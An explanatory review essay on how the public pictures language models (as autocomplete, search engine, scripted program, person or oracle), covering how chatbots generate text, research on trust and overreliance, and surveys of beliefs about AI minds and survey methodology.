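# How the public pictures language models, and how those pictures shape trust, misuse and attitudes to AI risk

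## Mental models, and how language models actually work

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots around these models. Few users have studied how chatbots work. Users all have some picture of what a chatbot is, though, and they rely on it when they decide what to ask, whether to believe the answer and whether to check it.

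Psychologists call such a picture a mental model. It is a person's working idea of what a system is and how it will behave, and they use it to decide what to do with the system. A folk theory is a mental model in the form of an informal explanation, often partial and shared by many people. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes a way of explaining and is not an insult, and that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories alongside their technical knowledge.

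Five pictures of chatbots come up again and again:

- the autocomplete view, that a chatbot only predicts likely next words;
- the search-engine view, that it looks up stored answers in a database or on the web;
- the program view, that it follows rules or scripts that people wrote;
- the person view, that it has a mind, feelings or intentions like a human being (treating it as if it had them also counts);
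- the oracle view, that it is an all-knowing or magical authority.

Surveys can measure how many people hold each view, but it is harder to establish whether a person's view affects their behavior. Researchers were studying that question with other machines long before chatbots existed.

### Thermostats and computer viruses

Home heating is a useful example of a mental model at work because all the behavior comes down to turning one dial. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) asked people in Michigan how their thermostats worked and how they used them, and inferred two folk theories from the answers. In the feedback theory, the furnace runs at a constant rate, and the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Heating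 engineers accept the feedback theory as a simplification and reject the valve theory.

In a cold house, someone with the feedback theory sets the temperature they want and waits, while someone with the valve theory turns the dial far past that temperature to warm the house faster, then turns it back down. One of Kempton's informants, a well-educated man called Bill, compared the dial to a gas pedal and described using it this way, though he sometimes held back because blasting the heat felt sinful to him. So even in the study's clearest case, what Bill did depended on his conscience as well as his mental model.

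Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but the estimate rests on small samples. Of 12 people interviewed in depth, two gave the full theory and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 rural houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, 24% to 46% would overshoot, depending on which questions came before.

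The evidence on behavior is incomplete because nobody interviewed the households whose thermostat settings were recorded. Automatic recorders had logged hourly settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses over two years. One household changed the setting at waking, at mealtimes and on going out, as the feedback theory would suggest. Another changed it almost every hour that somebody was awake, as one would expect of people balancing heat by hand. But Kempton conceded that a family quarrel over the right temperature could produce the same record. To show that a picture of a chatbot leads to a behavior, a study has to measure both in the same people.

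A wrong theory can also lead people to good decisions. The valve theory implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, which is true, though the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat the whole house. Kempton warned that converting everyone to the feedback theory might increase the country's energy use. Knowing how a system works inside (structural understanding) is therefore different from knowing how to use it (functional understanding), and a person can have either without the other.

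Folk theories also resist correction. During the interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace had switched itself on and off at night. Seven months later, he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

Rick Wash took the same approach to a more dangerous subject in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010). From interviews with 33 home computer users, he identified eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers, and then asked which expert security advice each model would give people a reason to follow. Some models made it reasonable to ignore the advice. People who thought that hackers go after the rich and important saw no point in protecting an ordinary home machine. People who pictured a virus as badly written software, harmful only to those who install it, thought that careful downloading made antivirus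 programs unnecessary. Attackers who quietly take over thousands of ordinary computers and use them to attack others benefit from these beliefs, because few of the users had a model in which their own computer was worth taking over.

In a follow-up, *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about their security beliefs and habits. People with weak beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report protecting their computers. How firmly someone holds a picture may therefore matter, as well as which picture they hold. The study relied on self-reports, though, and did not observe what people did.

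### Trust, reliance and overreliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person says or feels that a system can be depended on when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, acting on what the system says. A mental model is one of the beliefs at the start of the sequence, so its effect on behavior can weaken at every later step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because turning it on takes too long.

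People can trust a machine more than its abilities warrant, which is overtrust, or less, which is distrust. Research on industrial automation calls the corresponding behaviors misuse, relying on a system where one should not, and disuse, rejecting it where it would have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers.

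Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether a person trusts each function of a system separately. This matters for chatbots because the same one may summarize a letter well and get a date wrong in its next reply. People who picture a chatbot as a single thing tend to trust all its functions equally.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance on language models as accepting an output that is wrong, or handing over a decision that one should have kept. The first, narrower part of this definition is easier to measure. A programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever the programmer felt about the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues add that overreliance is usually unintentional, and they group its causes under three judgments: how likely the system is to be right,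 how likely the user is to be right without it, and how much is at stake. Someone's picture of a chatbot mostly affects the first judgment, so a tired person with no knowledge of the subject may rely on a chatbot while thinking poorly of it.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that measuring reliance only by how many errors users accept cannot separate a user who weighed the answer and judged badly from one who never weighed it. The two users could have quite different pictures of the language model.

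People can also lose out by making too little use of a model. Lin describes a 2024 randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, then about a year old, scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently before the model wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Both trials used the same model, so much of what people get from a system depends on how they work with it.

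### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of candidate i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "Take this tablet with a glass of" and, for simplicity, there are only four candidates, with invented scores.

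| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water | 5 | 98.0% | 83.9% | 59.8% |
| milk | 3 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| juice | 2 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| wine | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 4.9% |

The software around the model then picks one word. It may always take the most likely one or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. At a temperature of 1, "wine" comes up about once in 177 draws, and at 2, about once in 20. The software adds the chosen word to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. Sampling is why the same question can get two different answers, and why Lin insists on distinguishing what a model has learned (the whole table) from what a user sees (one draw from it).

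The scores come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of real text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the numbers above at T = 1, the penalty is 0.18 if the real text continues with "water" and 2.18 if it continues with "milk". Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its scores, to shrink the penalty. OpenAI says it does this over trillions of words, and that a single model can occupy supercomputers for months. It says the text comes from the public internet, from data that partners supply, and from material that users, paid trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also lists synthetic data.

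Predicting text well can require more than memorization. A model that has only memorized common calculations will do badly on uncommon ones when it has to continue text such as "17 × 23 =". A model whose weights carry out something like multiplication will have a lower penalty over the whole collection of text. The training objective favors whatever internal means predict the next token correctly, and it does not limit how complicated those means become.

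A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, changing the same weights, in a stage called post-training. In instruction tuning, they show it examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also reward models for correct solutions in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Many chatbots now write out long working before answering.

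A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but its context changes. The context is the text the model receives each time, and it consists of the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the surrounding software adds. To search the web, the model writes a query in a format the software recognizes. The software runs the search and adds material from the pages it finds to the context, and the model continues from there. The model still generates its reply token by token, so a chatbot can misreport a page it has just retrieved.

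Other tools use the same loop. The model writes a command, perhaps to run a calculation or send an email. A program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (2026) describes a model that browses the web and operates a computer this way. A chatbot in 2026 is therefore a predictor combined with a good deal of other software, and what a user gets depends on which parts are switched on.

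None of these stages guarantees that the output is true. A hallucination is false output that a language model presents as fact, and OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT will sometimes produce one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that false statements are written in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. Readers therefore can't easily tell them apart by their wording.

### Where each picture fits and where it fails

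Lin's paper is a useful check on the five views because Lin acknowledges some truth in each misconception before explaining the confusion in it. Lin lists six misconceptions: that models are just next-token predictors; that they give the average of the internet; that they only repeat memorized training data; that they remember everything about a user, or nothing; that safety training is a removable filter over a neutral core; and that they think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

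The autocomplete view is right that language models work by predicting text, but wrong to treat this as a limit on what they can produce, as people do when they say a model "only" predicts the next word. Lin's evidence against that step includes GeneGPT, an older language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although the underlying predictor had not changed. OpenAI's newer figures are clearer evidence. GPT-6 Astra, which also produces its text one token at a time, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve mathematical problems that had long been open.

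A language model learns a whole range of continuations, including rare ones, so the related picture of it as an "average of the internet" is wrong. Bland answers come mostly from companies' choices, such as a low temperature setting and cautious instructions. A model can go beyond its training data when people attach it to a program that scores its suggestions. Lin cites one such system, AlphaEvolve, which worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution for most of them and improved on several.

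The search-engine view is mostly false for a model on its own, but partly true for a chatbot with web search. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases", and although models do reproduce some famous or much-repeated passages word for word, most output recombines patterns from many sources. A chatbot with web search, however, does look things up. Lin reports that adding retrieved pages raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% on a test of current knowledge. Whether the view is right can therefore change from one reply to the next in the same conversation, so a user who holds it needs to notice whether a search took place.

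The program view is correct that people write parts of a chatbot. They write the standing instructions, the filters that block certain replies, and the rules by which trainers judge responses, but they don't write the replies. Lin's misconception about safety training, that good behavior is a separate layer someone could remove, is a related but more technical view. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is censored both by a separate layer and in its weights. Its official app has filters that interrupt answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but outside groups had to retrain or edit the weights to reduce the censorship there.

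The person view is persuasive partly because current models can follow a long conversation, reason through several steps and use information in unfamiliar contexts. But the view combines two judgments: that the system can reason and know (attributed intelligence), and that it can feel (attributed experience). Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. The comparison with a person also misleads people about memory. Lin distinguishes what is in the weights, what is in the current context, and what the product stores outside the model, such as a user profile or saved notes. A chatbot "remembers" a detail from last month only if the product saved it and puts it back into the context. The model does not learn from a chat while it is in progress, although OpenAI may train later models on conversations when users allow it, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

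Lin has no entry for the oracle view, in which a model knows everything, perhaps because few people in scientific publishing would admit to holding it. The view is more plausible than it was a few years ago, because a system can now answer well on law, cooking and differential equations within a minute. Ibrahim and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call this impression an illusion of universal competence. But a model can draw only on its weights, its context and its tools. If a fact is in none of them, the model can still write a sentence that appears to state it.

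### Whether words like "believe" fit at all

Calling the person view a mistake assumes that mental terms do not apply to language models, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sets consciousness aside and considers less demanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires.

Some people say that a language model is a mindless machine and that describing it in mental terms is false and inappropriate. They often argue from how the model works. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for instance, called a language model "just a statistical algorithm". Critics call this style of argument "justaism". Shevlin thinks it is hasty, and draws on David Marr's distinction, from the study of vision, between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical material it runs on. A true account of the procedure does not rule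 out a true account at another level, just as describing a person as neurons firing does not show that the person believes nothing. Shevlin grants that some mental concepts may depend on how a system is built inside, but holds that belief and desire depend on it less than others do.

A milder position treats mental talk as roleplay, useful in the way that it is useful to discuss what Hamlet wants. Shevlin finds this unstable. Companies design chatbots so that users will respond to them as if to people, and many users stop pretending. Roleplay also normally needs somebody who is playing the role. Shevlin's own proposal is that language models may qualify as minimal cognitive agents, to which one can ascribe something like beliefs and desires in a limited degree. (The idea of explaining a thing by ascribing beliefs to it has a longer history, notably in Daniel Dennett's three stances.)

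Lin argues instead that models have functional understanding, meaning they use information properly across many tasks, but no unified beliefs or intentions. Lin would have writers keep words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified roles. The two views are closer than they look. On both, fluent talk isn't enough to infer that a model has feelings, and the fact that it works by prediction doesn't settle whether it understands. They differ on whether an ordinary user who says "it believes the shop is open" has made an error.

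The dispute affects how researchers study the public, because they cannot count every mental verb as evidence of the person view. Shevlin separates ironic attributions, which people would withdraw if pressed, from unironic ones, which they would stand by, but admits that the line is often blurred. Someone who says a chatbot "wants" to please them may be joking or making a fair point about its training.

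### Two medicines

Suppose a woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. She has a sore knee and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so the right answer is that she should not take it without asking a doctor or pharmacist.

Her question enters the context after the company's standing instructions. Many training texts mention the interaction, so the model will very probably produce the warning from its weights alone. The product may also run a search and add a page from a health service to the context. Training texts would contain less about two rarely combined drugs, so a fluent error would be more likely. In both cases, the system does not have her kidney results or a record of the aspirin she takes each morning unless she types that information in or the product has saved it.

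Two versions of the case distinguish the five views. In one, the chatbot gives the correct warning. In the other, it says pleasantly but wrongly that the combination is fine. The following are hypotheses about what she would do if she held each view, worked out as Kempton worked out what a valve theorist does with a dial.

Someone who holds the autocomplete view expects a language model to produce words that sound right, whether or not they are true. She will probably ask a pharmacist before believing a false reassurance, which protects her. But she might also dismiss a correct warning as boilerplate, which would harm her. A study that tests only wrong answers would detect the benefit but miss the harm.

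If she pictures the model as a search engine, she would probably type only the two drug names, as she would in a search box, and leave out her age, her dose and the aspirin. She would assume the reply came from a medical website. If it were wrong, she would suspect an outdated page rather than think the model had made it up. If the product shows links, she is the user most likely to open them. If it ran no search, she may well not notice, and would trust the answer as much as one with a source attached.

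Someone with the program view assumes that a person at the company wrote a rule for questions about drugs. She should therefore expect the same answer every time and see no reason to ask again, although that is an easy way to expose an unstable answer. She may also take the tablet, reasoning that the company would never have allowed a dangerous reply. If the chatbot declined to answer, she would reword the question to get around the rule.

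With the person view, she would probably tell the chatbot more, such as how she hurt her knee and what the doctor said in spring, which could improve the answer. She might also assume that it remembers the kidney trouble she mentioned weeks ago and would speak up if it were worried, and so leave out the one fact that mattered. The person view includes two judgments that could affect her differently. If she thinks the chatbot is intelligent, she has a reason to accept its medical claims. Believing that it has feelings gives her a reason to confide in it or be polite to it, but much less clearly a reason to take the tablet.

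Her behavior is easiest to predict if she sees the system as an oracle. She acts on any reply without checking it, and she asks questions the system has no information to answer, such as whether the unlabeled pills in her drawer are still good. She would do well in the version with the correct warning and worst of all in the other version.

Most people mix these pictures, as Kempton suspected most Americans mixed the two theories of the thermostat. Relying on a chatbot may also change how people picture it. A woman who has acted on its advice for a year without trouble may come to think of it as an oracle because she already relies on it. A rival hypothesis, which involves no mental model, is that she takes the tablet because her knee hurts, the pharmacy is shut and the answer arrived in four seconds. If so, women with all five views will take it at about the same rate.

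## Surveys of what people think a chatbot is

Nobody has counted how many real users resemble each version of the woman with the sore knee, but several surveys come close. Some pollsters gave people a list of explanations to choose from. Others asked for a comparison in people's own words, or whether AI systems have minds. The results can look contradictory, with the search-engine view, for example, at 45% using one method and 9% using another.

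### Choosing an explanation from a list

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and weighted the answers to match the population. The institute published its full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026), by the education scholar Punya Mishra, analyzes the questions about how AI works. Most respondents (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer knew what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt.

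| Answer chosen | Share |
| --- | --- |
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The first and third answers match the search-engine view and the program view. The answer chosen by the 28% describes how a language model works without adding that it can do nothing more, so the figure does not measure the autocomplete view. Some of those respondents may think little of chatbots, and others may be in awe of them. The 6% think an actual employee is typing, so they do not hold the person view either.

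The four shares add up to 100%, so no one was counted as unsure, although 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. Random guessing can't explain much of the result. A quarter of random guessers would have chosen the human writer, and only 6% of the sample did, so at most about 24% can have guessed at random. Without them, the share choosing lookup would be about 51%. More likely, people who had never considered the matter chose lookup because it sounded most familiar, since nearly everyone has looked something up on a computer.

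Regular users did no better. Of these, 27% correctly chose next-word guessing and 44% chose lookup. The margin of error was ±3.2 points for the whole sample and must be wider for users alone, so the survey could have missed a small difference in either direction. But if only about a quarter of regular users pick the right answer, using a chatbot does not teach most people how it works.

When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% of respondents correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third (33%) thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates were more likely to be right, while older people tended to choose the answer about programmers. The 23% were partly right, because companies do pay people to write model answers during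 post-training, though this is a small part of the process.

The institute also asked what "hallucination" means in AI. About half (51%) knew that it refers to a system making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Non-users did slightly better than users, at 52% to 49%, but the gap is too small to mean much. The question tested knowledge of a piece of jargon, and someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant may never have heard the word. The result therefore doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that half the public does not know that AI can make things up.

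The lookup question has its own weakness, because many chatbots could search the web by 2025. Respondents whose chatbot puts links under its replies have seen it look things up, so they may choose the only one of the four answers that mentions doing so. Mishra suspects that people who believe in the database will place unwarranted trust in what they read. This is reasonable, but the analysis does not compare trust between people who gave different answers.

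*Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* covers two representative surveys in Germany. The second included a test of 15 statements about software that writes text, and respondents didn't have to choose an answer. Of roughly 1,000 respondents, 120 got none right and only two got 14 right, although 40% of the sample had used ChatGPT. Someone guessing true or false at random would get all 15 wrong about once in 33,000 attempts, so most of those 120 people presumably said they didn't know. Some of Searchlight's 45% may not have known either.

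### Twelve thousand metaphors

An open question avoids suggesting answers. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Respondents read that accuracy was not the point, then completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, at a rate of about 1,000 a month from May 2023 to August 2024, except for four months. They disabled pasting, discarded 276 answers that read too much like ChatGPT's, and ended up with 11,790 usable metaphors.

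To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A program shortened the lists and found 50 groups of similar metaphors, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For instance, the group they called "synthesizer" includes both a chef combining ingredients and the stringing together of ideas. About a fifth of the answers had not fitted any of the original 50 groups. The researchers added these to the nearest of the 20 if they were similar enough, which left around 1,160 answers unsorted.

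The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers made up 4%, friends 2% and gods 1%. About 6% volunteered the oracle view, if it includes genies, gods and fairy-tale figures. A generous estimate for the person view is 17%, which counts assistants, children, teachers and friends.

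None of the 20 groups corresponds to the autocomplete view. A few people volunteered it, including one who wrote "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding", but too few to form a group. When given a list of explanations, however, more than a quarter of Americans pick next-word prediction.

Cheng and colleagues also scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they had a language model estimate how probable the sentence would be with a human pronoun in place of "AI", and how probable with "it":

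A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )

"He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" gets a score above zero and counts as human-like. To measure warmth, the researchers took words that earlier research had linked to warmth, averaged the lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and subtracted the average for words linked to coldness. The result is a direction in the space of meanings, and the more closely a metaphor points that way, the warmer it is. They measured competence the same way.

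These scores can be badly wrong for individual answers. "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm, while a comparison of AI to a forever friend who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Averaging over thousands of answers helps if the errors don't all lean the same way. Using a human noun for AI is also weak evidence that someone thinks it has a mind. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, a study of teenagers' metaphors, one student called generative AI a friend because it is always there, which doesn't require a mind. Another called it a brain because it collects data and makes it meaningful.

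Over the period, perceived human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a god, and less often to a computer, a search engine or a mirror. A 41% rise in a similarity score has no everyday meaning, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. Different people answered each month, so the trend could reflect people changing their minds, friendlier products, or a change in who was joining Prolific. The data end in August 2024, before many of today's users had tried a chatbot.

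### Which metaphors went with trust

After giving their metaphor, participants answered three questions about how far they trusted AI and five about whether they meant to use it. Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict those answers, adding information in three steps. Demographics, the month and how much a person used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 kinds of metaphor added 3 percentage points, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added another 6, for a total of 21%. The same information explained 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI.

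Demographics and use alone explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI. Adding what they compared AI to raised this to 21%, which still left nearly four-fifths unexplained. Cheng and colleagues also describe the gain as 75% more explained variance, a relative figure that makes the same increase sound larger.

Use of AI was the strongest predictor of trust, followed closely by warmth and competence. In the full model, people who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Comparisons to an assistant, friend, teacher or library were also associated with trust, but not once the warmth and competence scores were included. The library result may be relevant to the search-engine view, which similarly treats AI as a store of answers. The god and thief results are based on 141 and 57 people, respectively.

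The results may be circular, because someone who already likes and trusts AI will tend to choose a pleasant comparison, and the warmth score then reflects that liking. If so, the metaphor partly measures trust a second time and only partly shows how the person thinks the system works. The order of the questions may have added to the problem, because a person who has just typed that AI is a thief is likely to rate it negatively. Cheng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the metaphor or the trust came first.

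Differences between groups also suggest that seeing AI as human-like doesn't simply lead people to trust it. Women and nonbinary people gave more human-like metaphors than men and trusted AI less, while older people and people of color also gave more human-like metaphors but trusted it more. Across individual answers, human-likeness correlated weakly with warmth (0.17) and hardly at all with competence (−0.07). If seeing AI as a person affects trust, the effect probably depends on what kind of person someone has in mind.

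### Why the search-engine view gets 45% or 9%

Two more surveys add to the puzzle but also help explain it. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), an Elon University survey, asked 500 American users of language models in January 2025 what they use them for, among other things.

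| Survey | What people had to do | Share for search or lookup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Name the first technology that "AI" brings to mind | 3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Complete the sentence "AI is like…" | 9% |
| Searchlight, from Mishra | Pick one of four accounts of how AI answers a prompt | 45% |
| Rainie | Say whether they ever use a model to find facts quickly, like a search engine | 68% |

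The same person could appear in the last two rows and neither of the first two without contradicting himself, because each question is about something different: what AI brings to mind, what he would compare it to, how it produces an answer, and what he uses it for. For example, AI might make him think of the Terminator, but he might compare it to an assistant because he gives it jobs to do. He might also suppose that it looks its answers up, and use ChatGPT to check opening hours.

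Part of the gap comes from how the surveys grouped answers. Searchlight's respondents were divided among four answers, while Cheng and colleagues' respondents could write anything, and their answers fell into 20 groups. Each written answer also counted toward only one group, even if it fit more than one. One participant called AI a smart scientific calculator with access to the internet, which counted as a tool. Another imagined Google pretending to be a human, which counted as a search engine. Adding the 5% who mentioned a library or an encyclopedia would bring the total for stored answers to 14%, still far below Searchlight's 45%.

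The surveys also differed in what they covered. A question about responding to a prompt is about chatbots, whatever term is used, while a question about "AI" covers much more. Even in 2026, only about three in ten of Pew's respondents thought of chatbots first when asked about AI. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction, 7% thought of images and videos, and 4% gave a negative opinion instead of naming a technology. Some of the 8% of Cheng and colleagues' participants who compared AI to a robot probably had robots from films in mind.

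The difference in dates is a less likely explanation. Searchlight's survey came a year after the last metaphors were collected, but search-engine comparisons had been getting rarer, so a later survey should have produced a lower figure.

The 45% is therefore best read as the share of Americans who accept lookup as an explanation when they see it beside three others, and the 9% as the share for whom it is the most natural comparison. The difference matters for predicting behavior, because an explanation that a person has to be shown may play no part when they are deciding whether to take a tablet. Kempton's informant Bill, by contrast, compared his thermostat to a gas pedal without being shown a list, and he turned the dial accordingly.

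### Belief in AI minds

Estimates of the person view vary even more. The longest series comes from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its 2021 and 2023 waves. The survey defined sentience for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". In 2023, 18.8% of US adults said that some existing robots or AIs are sentient, 42.2% said that none are, and 39.0% were not sure. The answers had not changed significantly since 2021, although ChatGPT was released in between.

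Respondents to the survey also rated separate abilities on sliders from 0 to 100, and their ratings support the distinction between attributed intelligence and attributed experience. For large language models in 2023, the average was 57.7 for thinking analytically and 48.0 for being rational, but 32.7 for experiencing emotions and 31.9 for having feelings. These averages don't show how many people hold each view, since a score of 32 for having feelings could mean that everyone faintly suspects it, or that a third of people are fairly sure and the rest have dismissed the idea.

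On the same sliders, respondents gave "robots/AIs" in general higher average ratings than language models for every trait, including 67.1 for analytical thinking and 36.5 for feelings. The definitions that Anthis and colleagues gave respondents might alone have produced this gap, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people see less of a mind in a chatbot than in AI at large. The researchers described robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" and mentioned virtual copies of human brains, but described language models as algorithms trained on massive datasets.

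In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 US residents and found that a majority granted some possibility that a language model has conscious experience. Those who did were also more inclined to attribute other mental states that involve feeling, so their answers were consistent. Live Science overstated the finding in its headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, which presented a possibility as a belief.

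The wording of the scale explains much of the difference between the two surveys. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), a later advice-taking experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, used a scale from prior work on which 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences and 100 meant that it clearly does. Anyone who chooses a number above 1 on such a scale leaves the possibility open. AIMS gives a similar result if counted the same way, since "yes" and "not sure" together come to 58%. The two surveys may have found similar views, with a minority who believe AI is conscious and a larger number who would not rule it out.

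Non-experts may also mean something different by "conscious" than experts do. Live Science reports the researchers' view that lay people do not understand phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be a creature) as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. A respondent might call a chatbot conscious because it keeps track of a conversation. The University of Waterloo's statement on the study links consciousness to planning, acting intentionally and self-control, which are closer to intelligence than to feeling.

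Rainie's survey mostly asked users how models appear to them. 40% said that the model they use most acts like it understands them at least some of the time, 39% that it shows the capacity to think and reason, 25% that it acts like it makes moral judgments, and 22% that it seems to express empathy. A person can agree with "acts like" and "seems to" while being certain that the model understands and feels nothing, so these questions collect ironic attributions, in Shevlin's sense, along with sincere ones. The 40% figure also depends on the cutoff. It rises to 70% if it includes the further 30% who said that the model acts like it understands them "at least a small amount of the time".

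Almost half of these users (49%) thought the model was smarter than they are, and 26% thought it was a lot smarter. Women were more likely than men to say "a lot" (30% against 20%). Attributing this intelligence to the model could be the start of an oracle view, but people can also think someone is smarter than they are and still check that person's work, as many would with an accountant and a tax return.

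Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*, and asked those who use chatbots at least weekly how human-like the interactions feel. 12.1% said "not at all", 44.9% "slightly", 36.2% "moderately" and 5.3% "completely". These figures don't measure how many users think the chatbot is conscious. A quarter thought of their chatbot as more male than female, and 15.7% as more female than male.

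In September 2025, 37% of Americans told the polling company Verasight that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it does not, and 16% were unsure. The title of Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* is fair, but the company put this question to only 353 of the 1,519 people in its *2025 August AI Survey* (2025). Each share has a margin of error of ±6.8 points, so the 10-point difference between them is uncertain by about 12 points, and the public could be evenly split.

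Fewer than a fifth of American adults say a chatbot has feelings when the question is worded strictly. Looser questions about how a chatbot acts or feels to use can get a yes from most of its users.

### Who answers

Many studies of attitudes to AI, including those by Cheng and colleagues and by Enock and Margetts, recruit through Prolific. Its "representative sample" option fills quotas for characteristics such as age and sex. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) tested this option in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* by running the 2024 AIMS survey twice, once with 1,510 people from Prolific and once with 1,099 from Ipsos and other panels. They matched the second sample to the census more fully.

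The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Ipsos sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already exists, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure. In the Prolific sample, 11% believed it, 64% did not, and 25% were unsure. Prolific's participants were more educated, more liberal, less religious and far more familiar with AI. Of these participants, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

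Weighting the Prolific answers so that the sample resembles the country would probably not close the gaps with Ipsos. Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of each gap came from differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. These differences explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern about AI. For the perception of minds in AI, Prolific averaged 40.6 out of 100 and Ipsos 45.6, but based on background alone, the Prolific sample should have scored higher than the Ipsos sample. People who answer surveys on Prolific must also differ from people who don't in some other way that nobody has measured.

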